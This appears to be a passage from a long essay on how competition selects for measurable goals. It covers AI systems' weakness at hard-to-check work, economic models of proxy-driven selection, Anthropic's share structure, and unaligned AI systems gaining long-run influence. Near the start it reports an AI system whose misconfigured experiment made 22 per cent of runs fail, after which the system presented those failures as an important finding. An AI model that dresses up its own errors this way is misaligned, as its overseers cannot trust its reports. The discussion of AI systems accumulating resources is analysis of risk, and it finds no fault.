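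The research group Epoch AI tested AI systems on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, the two best systems met 65 per cent of the standards Epoch sets for employees. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the systems it was testing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic when asked for one in Epoch's style. But it usually made an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and Epoch has now partly automated the making of basic charts.

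Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six newer or competing systems. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Anthropic systems reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, even though they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the systems reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better human work.

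That last result is relevant to Christiano's answer to Dai because an owner who can't judge a plan for protecting a fortune might ask a second AI system to evaluate it. If AI evaluators overrate AI work, their approval is weak evidence that the plan is good.

Figures from inside OpenAI are similarly uneven, but the agents' success rates don't closely match how easy the work is to check. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's AI agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and 79 per cent of checks on training runs. They failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running AI models after training. Engineers can usually test such code by running it, so a checkable task can still be very hard for AI. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026)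 described agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, while people set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Whether the gap is closing

AI systems are getting better at work that is hard to judge. METR's ratings for test design rose within a year. In an earlier trial at Epoch, AI failed every task that one researcher took from his own job. The best average score is now 82 per cent. That score rose by 17 points between Epoch's October and November rounds, if Epoch graded both the same way.

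It is much less clear that AI's performance on work that is hard to check is catching up with its performance on checkable work, which is also improving quickly. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability have clearly improved faster since 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to grade them. Naam compares the length of task that AI systems complete 80 per cent of the time in real work with estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores. The estimates are 33 times as long as the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one from Google, and Naam says the gap is widening.

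Those ratios probably overstate the effect of measurability, because tasks inside a company also involve missing context and awkward software, and some may be impossible. The two kinds of work also lack a common scale, since METR can express progress on checkable tasks in hours but relies on researchers' ratings for test design. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Present evidence shows that the gap persists, but nobody can say with much confidence how fast it is changing.

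If the philanthropist can earn money first and pursue their purpose later, this matters little until they spend the money. AI systems that are good at checkable work help the philanthropist and the collector earn money equally well, and the philanthropist can wait for systems with better judgement before spending it.

Some actors can't separate growing their wealth from pursuing their goal. A family that wants its newspaper to inform people well has to own and run the newspaper, which requires judgements that AI handles poorly. Suppose this reduces the growth of the family's wealth from 5 to 4 per cent a year. If AI systems learn to make such judgements within ten years, the family ends up about 9 per cent poorer than a rival whose wealth grew at 5 per cent, and then keeps pace with it. If they never learn, the family is 62 per cent poorer than the rival after a century and still falling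 behind.

The gap can also cost actors of every kind some of their wealth, because protecting wealth depends partly on security, trust and control, which are hard to check. Owners are most at risk if they let AI systems both manage their assets and judge how well they are managed. An owner who keeps good human judges for the hard-to-check work should have an advantage for as long as the gap lasts, whether the owner's final goal is easy or hard to measure.

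## Measurable results when others supply the resources

Most organisations depend on resources that others choose to give them. Donors fund charities, shareholders fund companies, grant committees fund laboratories, and voters give governments power. These backers want to reward success, but they can only do so when they see it.

Suppose a donor gives two charities 100 units of money a year, split equally at first. With each unit of money, the first charity does 3 units of good that the donor can see and 1 that the donor can't. The second does 2 units of visible good and 4 of hidden good. Each year the donor divides the next 100 units in proportion to the visible good each charity did that year. After five years the first charity receives 88 of the 100 units. Visible good has risen from 250 to 288 units a year, while total good has fallen from 500 to 423.

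In this example, competition selects for measurability rather than short horizons. All the good happens within the year, so patience makes no difference. If the donor could see everything, the same rule would move money to the second charity just as fast.

In some situations, competition favours visible results even when backers understand exactly what is going on and can allow for what the figures leave out.

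### Investors who know better

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) modelled a company whose earnings have a lasting part that changes slowly and a temporary part that is different every year. Nobody can observe the two parts separately, so investors forecast future earnings from past and present ones, and a good year raises the share price.

Managers can increase this year's earnings at the expense of next year's. For example, they might spend less on serving clients, or charge higher prices and lose customers later. Outsiders can't see how much managers borrow from future earnings in this way. The first unit borrowed costs only the normal return *r*, but each further unit costs more, because managers must give up increasingly profitable investments. The company is worth most if they borrow nothing.

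Managers care about today's share price because they expect to part with a fraction *s* of their shares at that price. An extra unit of earnings raises investors' forecast for every later year by *α*, which adds *α*/*r* to the price. The managers get a fraction *s* of that gain and bear only 1 − *s* of next year's cost, so they borrow until

next year's cost of the last unit = (1 + *r*)/(1 − *s*) × (1 + *sα*/*r*).

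If the return is 10 per cent, *s* = 0.05 and *α* = 0.2, the cost of the last unit is 1.27, so managers give up investments returning as much as 27 per cent, although shareholders would accept 10 per cent.

Suppose the company would earn 100 a year without any borrowing, and the cost of borrowing rises steadily from 1.10 for the first unit to 1.27 for the last. If managers borrow 17.4 every year, they also lose 20.6 every year to the previous year's borrowing, so they report earnings of 96.8. Investors know what managers in this position do, so they add 3.2 to the reported figure and correctly conclude that the company could earn 100.

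The managers gain nothing by borrowing, but they can't easily stop. If they did, they would report only 79.4 in the first year. Investors would assume the managers had borrowed as usual and that business had been bad. They would lower their forecast by about 3.5 a year, and the share price would fall by 3.6 per cent. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would prefer an outcome that neither can reach alone.

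Shareholders in the model discount all future earnings at the normal rate of return, so none of them is impatient. More patient investors would make the problem worse, because a lasting rise in earnings is worth more to them and managers therefore gain more by appearing to have achieved one. If *r* is 2 per cent and nothing else changes, the formula gives a cost of 1.61, so managers give up investments that return up to 61 per cent.

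Even traders who plan to sell soon have no general reason to oppose slow projects. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that they can profit from a long-term investment before it pays off, since the share price may rise as soon as the market learns of it. The investments most at risk in Stein's model are those that outsiders can't distinguish from ordinary running costs, unlike a new factory, which investors can see even though it may take ten years to pay for itself.

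Stein gives an example in which a company's losses became more visible to investors. In 1980 Analog Devices, an American semiconductor maker, set up a subsidiary to invest in small technology firms. Analog could at first leave those firms' continuing losses out of its own earnings, but in 1985 the accounting rules changed and it had to include them. The subsidiary invested $9.7 million in 1984, but only $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987. Analog's spending on its own research kept growing, so the company was not cutting research in general. The new rule changed what investors saw in the earnings figures and had no effect on how long the projects took to pay off. This is only one company, and Stein wanted a broader study.

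The economist Michael Jensen did not accept that investors cause such problems. He pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment. Stein replied that one would expect this if managers approved only unusually profitable projects, because a project that returns 27 per cent is better news than one that returns 10. Jensen also believed that pressure from investors stops managers from wasting money. Stein accepted that leaving managers alone has drawbacks as well as advantages, so his model doesn't show that less pressure is always better.

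### A fund that loses its clients

Stein's managers change their behaviour but keep their jobs. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines investment funds that buy underpriced assets with their clients' money and wait for the price to recover. In the paper, clients move their money away from fund managers who are right about what the assets are worth.

Suppose there is one unit of an asset that is certain to be worth 1 at the third of three dates. Other traders are too pessimistic and will spend only 0.7 on it at the first date. Funds that know its true value have 0.2 to invest. There is a 10 per cent chance that the pessimists will spend even less at the second date, but the funds think this risk worth taking and invest everything, which raises the price to 0.9.

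The unlikely then happens, and the pessimists cut their spending to 0.6. Clients see only that the funds have lost money. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the prices at the first two dates, the funds now have

0.2 × [1 + *a*(*p*₂/*p*₁ − 1)],

where *a* measures how strongly clients react to returns. At *a* = 1 they leave what remains in the funds, and at higher values they withdraw some of it. The price at the second date is 0.6 plus whatever the funds still have. Withdrawals therefore lower the price, which increases the losses and causes more withdrawals. Solving the two equations together gives the following results.

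| Clients' reaction (*a*) | Price at the second date | Money left in the funds | Part of their holdings the funds must sell | Money in the funds at the third date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.771 | 0.171 | None | 0.222 |
| 1.2 | 0.764 | 0.164 | 4% | 0.214 |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.120 | 25% | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0 | All | 0 |

Shleifer and Vishny use the second row as their example. In the third row, the funds sell a quarter of their holdings at 0.72 a unit, a price at which any buyer is sure to make 39 per cent.

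The clients are patient, since the model has no discounting, and they want the highest expected return. But they don't understand the strategy and can't tell whether a loss is due to bad luck or a bad manager, so a loss reasonably makes them trust the manager less. If they could see that the asset was worth 1, they would leave their money in the fund or add to it. Withdrawals, like the floor on wealth in the earlier example, can remove an actor before its gains arrive, but here the danger depends on what outsiders can judge.

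Arnold (2006) proved in *Anything is Possible* that the model has no equilibrium for some parameter values and several for others. With the numbers used here, an equilibrium exists whenever *a* is below 3. Shleifer and Vishny mention that real clients may be slow to withdraw their money, and that a fund with several strategies is unlikely to lose on all of them at once. They still expect forced sales to matter when prices are furthest from assets' true values.

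Some funds are better protected from client withdrawals. A manager who invests their own money has no clients to lose. Other funds forbid withdrawals for one to three years, but this is uncommon because clients fear being stuck with a bad manager. Shleifer and Vishny expect clients to be more forgiving towards old funds with a good record, which should therefore earn more in the long run than new ones. A patient new fund with the same strategy and skill is at a disadvantage until it has a record.

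### Laboratories that publish more

Backers can also spread a method by giving its users more chances to teach it. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) shows this happening in a simulation of 100 laboratories whose scientists never cheat.

Each laboratory has a level of effort between 1 and 100. Careful work takes longer, so in each round a laboratory starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(effort). One in ten new hypotheses is true. Every laboratory recognises a true hypothesis 80 per cent of the time, and it mistakes a false one for true with probability 0.8/(1 + 0.2 × effort). Journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones.

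After each round, the simulation selects ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then selects another ten at random, and the one with the most credit for publications founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with occasional small changes. All laboratories start with an effort of 75. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation 50 times for a million rounds each, and effort fell towards the minimum.

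| Effort | Papers per 100 rounds | True findings | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 19.9 | 6.1 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 68.0 | 8.0 | 60.0 |

A laboratory that makes the least possible effort publishes almost nine times as many papers as one whose effort starts at 75, but 88 per cent of its findings are false, compared with 36 per cent for the other laboratory. It also makes a few more true discoveries, but readers can't tell which ones they are.

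Speed helps the careless laboratories so much in the simulation because committees count papers and can't check them. If committees could see which findings were true, and subtracted the false ones from the total, the careful laboratory, which is the slowest, would win with a score of 2.2, and the others would score less than zero.

Scientists check one another's work by repeating studies, so Smaldino and McElreath added replication to their model. A laboratory received half as much credit for a replication as for a new finding, and journals published all replications, whatever the result. If a laboratory's own finding failed to replicate, it lost 100 times the credit it had received for that finding. At first 1 per cent of studies were replications, and laboratories could inherit a tendency to do more or fewer. In the published results, this share rose slowly to about 8 per cent, but effort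 still collapsed.

Those results came from a program with an error. It always used the starting rate of replication, even when a laboratory had inherited a different one. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports that Kohrt rebuilt the model from its written description before looking at the original code. With the error corrected, replication spread until it made up nearly all research after about 730,000 rounds, and then declined.

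Journals published every replication, so at first a laboratory could do well by replicating carelessly. Later, effort was so low that most tests of new hypotheses gave positive results, and careless new research brought more credit than replication. Effort still fell to the level that Smaldino and McElreath had reported, but this took more than a million rounds. They acknowledged the error in a correction to their paper (2023) and kept their conclusions.

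Forcing laboratories to replicate more didn't solve the problem either. When half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached the minimum. Smaldino and McElreath looked for the reason in a simpler model with only careful and careless laboratories. With enough replication, the careful ones scored higher on average, but the highest scores went to careless laboratories that nobody had caught. In the full model, the highest scorers are the ones that start new laboratories. If backers had chosen at random from all the laboratories with above-average scores, luck would have mattered less.

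In *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) looked at ways to change what gets rewarded and found that publishing negative results and awarding some grants by lottery can slow the decline. Some journals already accept studies based on their plans, before anyone knows the results, and these studies report negative results much more often than others.

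How closely the simulation resembles real science is uncertain. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of published research in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, despite repeated advice to use larger samples. That fits their argument, but the simulation predicts that methods get worse, not just that they fail to improve. They also cite a French research agency whose newly hired evolutionary biologists had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many committees try to judge quality, which the simulation leaves out.

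### How far a proxy can pull

*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) describes science as one of many cases of proxy-based competition. Hospitals compete on patient numbers, schools on test scores, parties on votes and companies on profit. Society wants something else in each case, such as health or knowledge, but uses the proxy to decide who gets ahead. Braganza calls a practice corrupt if it serves the proxy instead of the goal, even if nobody acts dishonestly.

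Braganza pictures the proxy and the goal as two directions with an angle between them. The cosine of this angle measures how much good people do if they work only for the proxy. At 60 degrees it is 0.5, so they achieve half as much as they would by working directly for the goal. At 90 degrees they achieve nothing, and at 120 degrees they do harm. The proxy is whatever decides the ranking, so it can include expert judgement.

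In Braganza's simulation, people choose how hard to work, and those with low scores risk being replaced by copies of those with high scores. Practices drift towards serving the proxy but stop before they serve it alone. Where they stop depends on how much information the proxy contains about the goal and how much people care about the goal itself. The laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation have no motive to pursue the goal itself, which helps to explain why their methods become as poor as the simulation allows.

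A police chief like the one in Clarke's example may thus accept a slightly worse crime figure for the sake of fairness. This restraint depends on people wanting more than a good score. It would disappear if their employer replaced them with software that pursued only the score, and a stronger proxy would then be the only protection left.

Braganza also found that people work hardest when competition is moderate. If nearly everyone loses, many have little hope of winning and work less, so more competition can both worsen practices and reduce effort.

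### A bias that corrects itself and one that lasts

Backers who rely on proxies often favour quick results as well as visible ones, because they can't yet measure what will happen in twenty years. These two biases can develop very differently over time, which is why Christiano worried more about "generalizations of short-term metrics" than about the metrics themselves.

Suppose backers judge three companies by their annual profits. The first does everything it can to raise profits now. The second invests more and waits. The third invests as much as the second, but also spends some of its profits on being honest with its customers in ways nobody can measure.

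| Company | Profit in the first year | Annual growth | When it overtakes the first company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit now | 100 | 2% | |
| Maximises later profit | 80 | 6% | After about 6 years |
| Maximises later profit and is honest | 70 | 6% | After about 9 years |

The first company initially looks better on the backers' figures, but within ten years the same figures show that it was a bad investment. Backers who keep records will learn this and look for companies like the second, without having to become more patient or measure anything new.

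The third company's profit, however, is always 12.5 per cent below the second's. If customers never notice its honesty, that honesty will never show up in the accounts, however long its backers wait. A patient backer who looks only at profit will choose the second company over the third every year for a century. This is a "generalization" of a short-term metric, because the backers have extended their measure into the future without adding what it leaves out.

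The bias toward short horizons doesn't always correct itself. Backers will see the result only if they let some patient companies last six years. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, backers may withdraw too soon, and then someone with their own money has to show that waiting works. In Stein's model, the borrowing continues even though everyone already knows it is wasteful. The bias toward measurable goals may also weaken, for example if someone invents a good test of honesty. But that requires a new way of measuring, whereas a slow company's profits can become visible with time alone.

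Christiano used the example of a company with 10,000 employees to explain why he thought institutions were weaker than individuals. The company may be much cleverer than any one employee, but it uses most of its influence to earn wages and dividends for people. When it behaves badly, it is usually because influential people want the money. On this view, a change in what shareholders want could still change the company. This view is less reassuring if shareholders want something they can't measure, since they would have no easy way to reward managers for providing it.

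### AI companies and their investors in 2026

Investors in AI companies will pay for results that are years away. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported that the company was expected to ask shareholders for patience in its first years on the market while it spent billions of dollars. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami's *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (2026) reported that the filing listed $417 billion of future leases for computing power and infrastructure.

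Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had already raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it. The company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It also recorded a loss of about $80 billion, which Mowshowitz attributed to an accounting rule that required it to revalue notes investors could exchange for shares, because the company's value had risen.

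These investors accepted a long wait for their payoff, but they had plenty to measure in the meantime. Anthropic's business had grown enormously, even if growth slowed in the third quarter. Stein's model would predict this combination. Current earnings are a poor guide to the future of a young company whose main products don't exist yet, so *α* is low and managers gain little by inflating them. Investors look at other signs, such as growth. Aghion and Stein (2008) compare a firm's choice between growth and profit margins to Holmström and Milgrom's problem of the worker with several tasks, and note that investors can shift their emphasis between growth and margins. A company that neglects its margins to please investors today may have to put margins ahead of growth in a few years.

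Aims that investors can't measure got less attention in the filing. In Mowshowitz's reading, it mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. This is one reader's judgement of a legal document written to sell shares. If he is right, Anthropic expected investors to care more about growth than about a goal whose success is hard for them to check.

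Investors can also turn away from a slow project without becoming less patient. Suppose a project has a 50 per cent chance of paying 100 a year for ever, starting in ten years, and is otherwise worthless. If investors lower the chance of success to 40 per cent, its value drops by 20 per cent. It drops by about as much if they keep the same forecast but raise their discount rate from 5 to 5.8 per cent. Someone who sees only the fall in value can't tell which happened. Slow projects are especially vulnerable to doubts about the forecast, because investors have to wait so long to find out whether it was right.

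Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic's founders took steps to protect themselves from investor pressure. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company had five classes of common stock and was offering only one to the public. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, while a separate trust elects most of the board. Two people familiar with the plans told The Information, for *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

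Such a structure lets a founder raise money from investors who want to sell next year and spend it on something that pays off in twenty years. Shareholders who dislike the plan can sell their shares, but they can't replace the managers or accept a hostile takeover. In Stein's model this lowers *s*, the fraction of their shares that managers expect to give up at today's price. The company can then grow with other people's money without changing its goals.

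However, the votes protect whatever the founders want. An impatient founder could use them to ignore patient shareholders, and a founder who is wrong about the future would be just as hard to remove. Popular AI notes that the arrangement could protect long-term research but leaves important decisions about safety to a small group.

Votes also don't oblige anyone to supply more money. Stein treats cash reserves as another protection, because a company that can pay for its own investments doesn't have to impress the buyers of new shares. Anthropic has $131 billion in reserve, but Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. Unless revenue covers the difference, the founders will have to persuade investors again, who will still judge the company by what they can see.

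## Goals that spend resources and goals that build them

Money that an actor spends on its final aims stops growing, whether the actor earned it or raised it from investors. The actor's growth therefore depends on how much it keeps as well as on how well it invests. If every invested pound becomes *R* pounds after a year, then

wealth next year = *R* × retained share × wealth this year.

The stamp collector in the earlier example owned 100 units, earned 5 and spent 3. The collector kept 102 of the 105 units, a retained share of 97.1 per cent, and 1.05 × 0.971 is about 1.02, or growth of 2 per cent. The example of the eight actors used a shorter formula for actors that spend only out of income, in which growth is the rate of return times the share of income retained. For the collector, that is 5 per cent × 0.4, which is also 2 per cent.

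An actor's share depends only on its growth relative to others, so no one's share would shrink if everyone kept a little less. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), a household's share of future AI labour depends on its accumulated wealth. Each household saves more to get a bigger share, but the extra saving cancels out, and they all consume less for no relative gain.

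An actor's values can affect either part of the formula. Spending on final aims lowers the retained share. Refusing to make money in certain ways lowers *R*, and a reputation for honesty may raise it.

### When goals spend

Two goals that cost the same in total can have very different effects on growth, depending on when the actor pays for them.

| When the actor spends | Example | Retained share |
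|---|---|---|
| Continuously, in proportion to its wealth | A religious order that gives away 1 per cent of its wealth every year | 99 per cent every year |
| A fixed amount each year | A family that pays for the upkeep of one lighthouse | Rises towards 100 per cent as the family gets richer |
| Only at the end | A fund that invests for two centuries and then builds a telescope | 100 per cent until the last year |
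| Never | An actor that wants growth for its own sake | 100 per cent |

For two hundred years, the telescope fund grows exactly as fast as the actor that never spends anything.

An actor's patience doesn't determine which row it belongs to. Suppose a species of frog will die out this year unless someone pays 20 units for a breeding programme. At 5 per cent, 20 units would grow to about 229 in fifty years, but no sum could bring the frog back, so a trust set up to protect it has to spend now. Patience can even be the reason for spending. Suppose the frog's survival, like the lasting prize in the earlier race, is worth 100 units today to a patient owner and 10 to an impatient one. If both would otherwise spend the 20 units on a party worth 20 to them, only the patient one saves the frog.

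Waiting helps an actor only while its money grows faster than the price of what it wants to buy. If the price of forest land rises by 7 per cent a year and its investments return 5 per cent, a conservation fund that waits fifty years can buy only 39 per cent as much forest as it could today.

An impatient actor may also save if it enjoys owning things. For example, a landowner with a discount rate of 20 per cent gets 1 unit of satisfaction from spending a unit of wealth now. Keeping it for a year gives him 1.05 units to spend later, which are worth only 0.875 today. But if owning it in the meantime gives him more than 0.125 units of satisfaction, he keeps it. He may do the same every year until he dies, and his fortune will grow as fast as that of someone saving for his great-grandchildren.

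### Fixed and proportional costs

Suppose two actors start with equal wealth, which would grow by 5 per cent a year if they spent nothing. Each year, one actor's goal costs 0.1 per cent of its *starting* wealth, and the other's costs 0.1 per cent of its *current* wealth. In the first year they pay the same.

| Years | Fixed cost: wealth compared with spending nothing | Proportional cost: wealth compared with spending nothing |
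|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 98.0% | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | 98.0% | 0.7% |

If *c* is the cost as a fraction of starting wealth and *r* is the growth rate, the actor with the fixed cost is left with

1 − (*c*/*r*) × [1 − (1 + *r*)^−*t*]

of what it would otherwise have had after *t* years. The bracket approaches 1, so the loss never exceeds *c*/*r*, which is 0.001/0.05 or 2 per cent. The actor with the proportional cost is left with (1 − *c*)^*t*, which falls towards zero.

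In both cases, the fraction that remains is the product of the fractions the actor keeps each year. This product stays above zero if the fractions the actor spends add up to a finite total, and otherwise shrinks towards zero. If the actor spends a fixed amount each year, the fraction it spends falls by about 5 per cent a year, so the total is finite. The actor can therefore pursue such a goal for ever and still keep nearly all of its relative position.

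The 2 per cent loss depends on the growth rate. At 1 per cent growth, the same fixed cost takes 10 per cent of what the actor would have had, and at 0.1 per cent the actor never grows. Smaller actors also lose a larger share. If the lighthouse costs 1 unit a year and investments return 5 per cent, a family with 1,000 units loses 2 per cent of its potential wealth, a family with 100 units loses 20 per cent, and a family with 20 units spends its whole return on the lighthouse.

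Even temporary growth can make a fixed cost trivial. After two centuries at 5 per cent, the actor in the table is about 17,000 times as rich as when it started. If growth then stopped, the actor could keep paying for its goal for about 17 million years.

### Happiness as cargo

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied this reasoning to the settlement of space. He argued that if nothing can travel faster than light, selection may eventually determine how long colonists at the frontier stay at each star and how many new ships they send out, whatever their ancestors wanted. The title refers to the fear that colonists would use up vast resources just to travel slightly faster.

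Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and the long-term future, answered this fear in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagined two neighbouring civilisations starting to colonise an otherwise empty region of the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy, interesting lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the furthest galaxies within range and only then start creating these lives.

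The Eudaimonians' probes would carry their values as data. A probe that builds copies of itself at each star needs an AI system, maps and a huge library of technology, and instructions to create happy lives later might add one part in a billion to that data. Since data storage is only a small part of a probe's mass, Shulman estimated that the extra instructions might slow it by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind. Differences in the distances between stars, or a collision with a meteorite, would matter far more.

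Slower travel is a proportional loss, because the Eudaimonians fall behind by a trillionth of a light-year for every light-year travelled. Shulman accepted that this would ruin them in an endless universe. If the two civilisations started 10 light-years apart, the Locusts would eventually get far enough ahead to surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything. But the Locusts would need to travel something like a trillion trillion light-years to build such a lead, and the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond the nearest few billion light-years out of reach. So a proportional loss can also be harmless if it is tiny and the race is short.

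Shulman gave another reason to expect the Eudaimonians' values to survive the journey. Computers can compare several copies of the same instructions and correct any mistakes, whereas living things make copying errors in every generation.

Hanson agreed in a comment that such a civilisation could end up with a large fraction of the unburned resources if it first competed as aggressively as everyone else, but he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

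The argument is weaker if burning resources gives a real advantage in speed. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to burn resources too, as long as they gained more than they burned. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, points out that Locusts would keep burning past that point. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, which makes no sense for anyone who wants to use galaxies. The Eudaimonians also couldn't negotiate a slower race, because the Locusts enjoy burning things.

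Physics limits how much the Locusts could gain this way. Raising a probe's speed from 99 to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy, but shortens a journey of a billion light-years by only about nine million years, less than 1 per cent of the travel time. Whether that head start is valuable depends on what happens when the slower side arrives.

It also depends on whether anyone can hold on to what they have reached. Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) assumes that even a moderately developed settlement can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take, although attackers might have enough resources for long-distance weapons that simply destroy settlements. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought defence in space was about 80 per cent likely to be easier than attack, and estimated that ignoring Locusts would lose about 20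 per cent of the future's value. The commenter also raised a major doubt, that the most efficient structures for using a star's energy may be easy targets.

If defence takes a lot of resources, the Eudaimonians have to keep devoting them to weapons as long as they have neighbours. Shulman conceded that this could interfere with very slow plans, such as using a star's energy over trillions of years to get more computation from it at lower temperatures. The Eudaimonians could still use the energy quickly, though they would get less from it.

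### One per cent against ninety-nine

Christiano considered a smaller version of the same problem in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose unaligned AI systems own 1 per cent of all resources and devote all of it to influencing the distant future. Humans own the other 99 per cent but devote only a tenth of it to the distant future. The AI systems' share of the resources devoted to the future is then

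1 / (1 + 9.9) = 9.2 per cent.

This is over nine times their share of all resources, but Christiano called it a one-time advantage that doesn't change how the competition works.

That is correct if humans divide their wealth once, putting 9.9 units into a fund for the future that they then leave alone, and spending the rest as they like. If the fund and the AI systems earn the same return, the AI systems still have 9.2 per cent after a thousand years.

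The advantage compounds if humans keep making the same choice. Suppose each generation inherits the fund, spends nine tenths of it and passes on the rest. The AI systems' share rises from 9.2 to 50 per cent after the next generation, and to 91 per cent after the following one. Their share also grows if humans keep their capital intact but spend nine tenths of each year's income. With a return of 5 per cent, human wealth grows by 0.5 per cent a year and the AI systems' wealth by the full 5 per cent, so the AI systems own half of all the wealth after about 105 years.

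So "devote a tenth" can describe a single decision or a habit, and Christiano's conclusion holds only for the single decision. Humans who wanted to protect their share would need a way to stop later generations from spending the fund.

A one-time advantage can also grow if larger actors earn higher returns. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post about settling space, describes an argument that if economic growth keeps accelerating, an actor that starts with more than half of all resources and doesn't trade would own an ever larger fraction. Suppose an actor with 60 units grows at 6 per cent a year and one with 40 units at 4 per cent, and each growth rate rises in proportion to the actor's wealth. The larger actor's share goes from 60 to 69 per cent in ten years and to 86 per cent in fifteen, even though both reinvest everything. Spending early would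 then reduce an actor's eventual share much more than spending the same amount late.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that even if the advantage happens only once, humanity could still lose much of the universe's potential value through the resulting loss of influence. People might also wish, after more thought, that they had cared more about the long term all along. Nine tenths of their wealth would then have gone to aims they no longer thought so important.

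Christiano answered that he was worried about people who don't understand or care about the distant future. He was particularly concerned that they might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which would be worse than dropping out of the competition. For example, if humans waste a tenth of their wealth and devote a tenth of the rest to the future, the AI systems' share rises only from 9.2 to 10.1 per cent. If humans give the wasted tenth to the AI systems instead, the share is 55 per cent.

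### Scruples

Some values leave an actor with less money even before it spends any, because they rule out ways of getting rich. Carlsmith distinguishes this from the usual worry in AI alignment, that making an AI system pursue good goals may be difficult or expensive. Even if doing so were free, an AI that served a scrupulous owner well would refuse to lie, cheat or steal, while a rival's might not. The most competitive strategy might also involve exploitation or tyranny. Someone who objects to suffering would then have to choose between their values and their competitive position, while a rival who had never considered the issue would use the strategy.

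Scruples usually cost an investor in proportion to its wealth. An investor that refuses to own certain companies gives up part of the return on every pound it owns, whereas a family maintaining a lighthouse pays the same amount however rich it gets.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund has measured the cost of its ethical limits on investment. The law forbids it to invest in, among others, companies that make nuclear weapons or land mines or take part in serious human rights violations. According to Arab News' *Norway’s $1 trillion wealth fund earned less money due to ethical considerations*, excluding companies on ethical grounds lowered its return by a total of 1.6 percentage points over the twelve years from 2006 to 2017, or at most about 0.13 per cent a year. At that rate, the fund would have about 88 per cent as much after a century as it would have had without the exclusions, and about 27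 per cent as much after a thousand years. However, the figure covers only one period, and in another the excluded companies might do worse than the rest.

Norway's parliament has already ordered the fund's managers to put off ethics-related investment decisions for almost a year, as Katz (2025) reports in *Norway Pension Giant’s ‘Ethical’ Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament*. Under interim guidelines, the Council on Ethics still passes on information about companies but no longer recommends excluding them, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The report also describes a broad public debate about Norway's policy on Palestine, in which the fund's investments had become an issue. None of this suggests that the fund was losing to less scrupulous rivals. An actor's scruples can weaken for political reasons long before a cost of 0.13 per cent a year has much effect on its wealth.

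A scruple puts an actor at a disadvantage only against rivals who don't share it. Carlsmith admits that it is a little unfair to choose the rival after deciding which values to defend, since a rival with bad aims may also have scruples, or weak people of its own to protect. He still worries that liberal societies have mostly shown their strength over about a hundred years, which is a short trial given how many political systems people or AI systems might invent.

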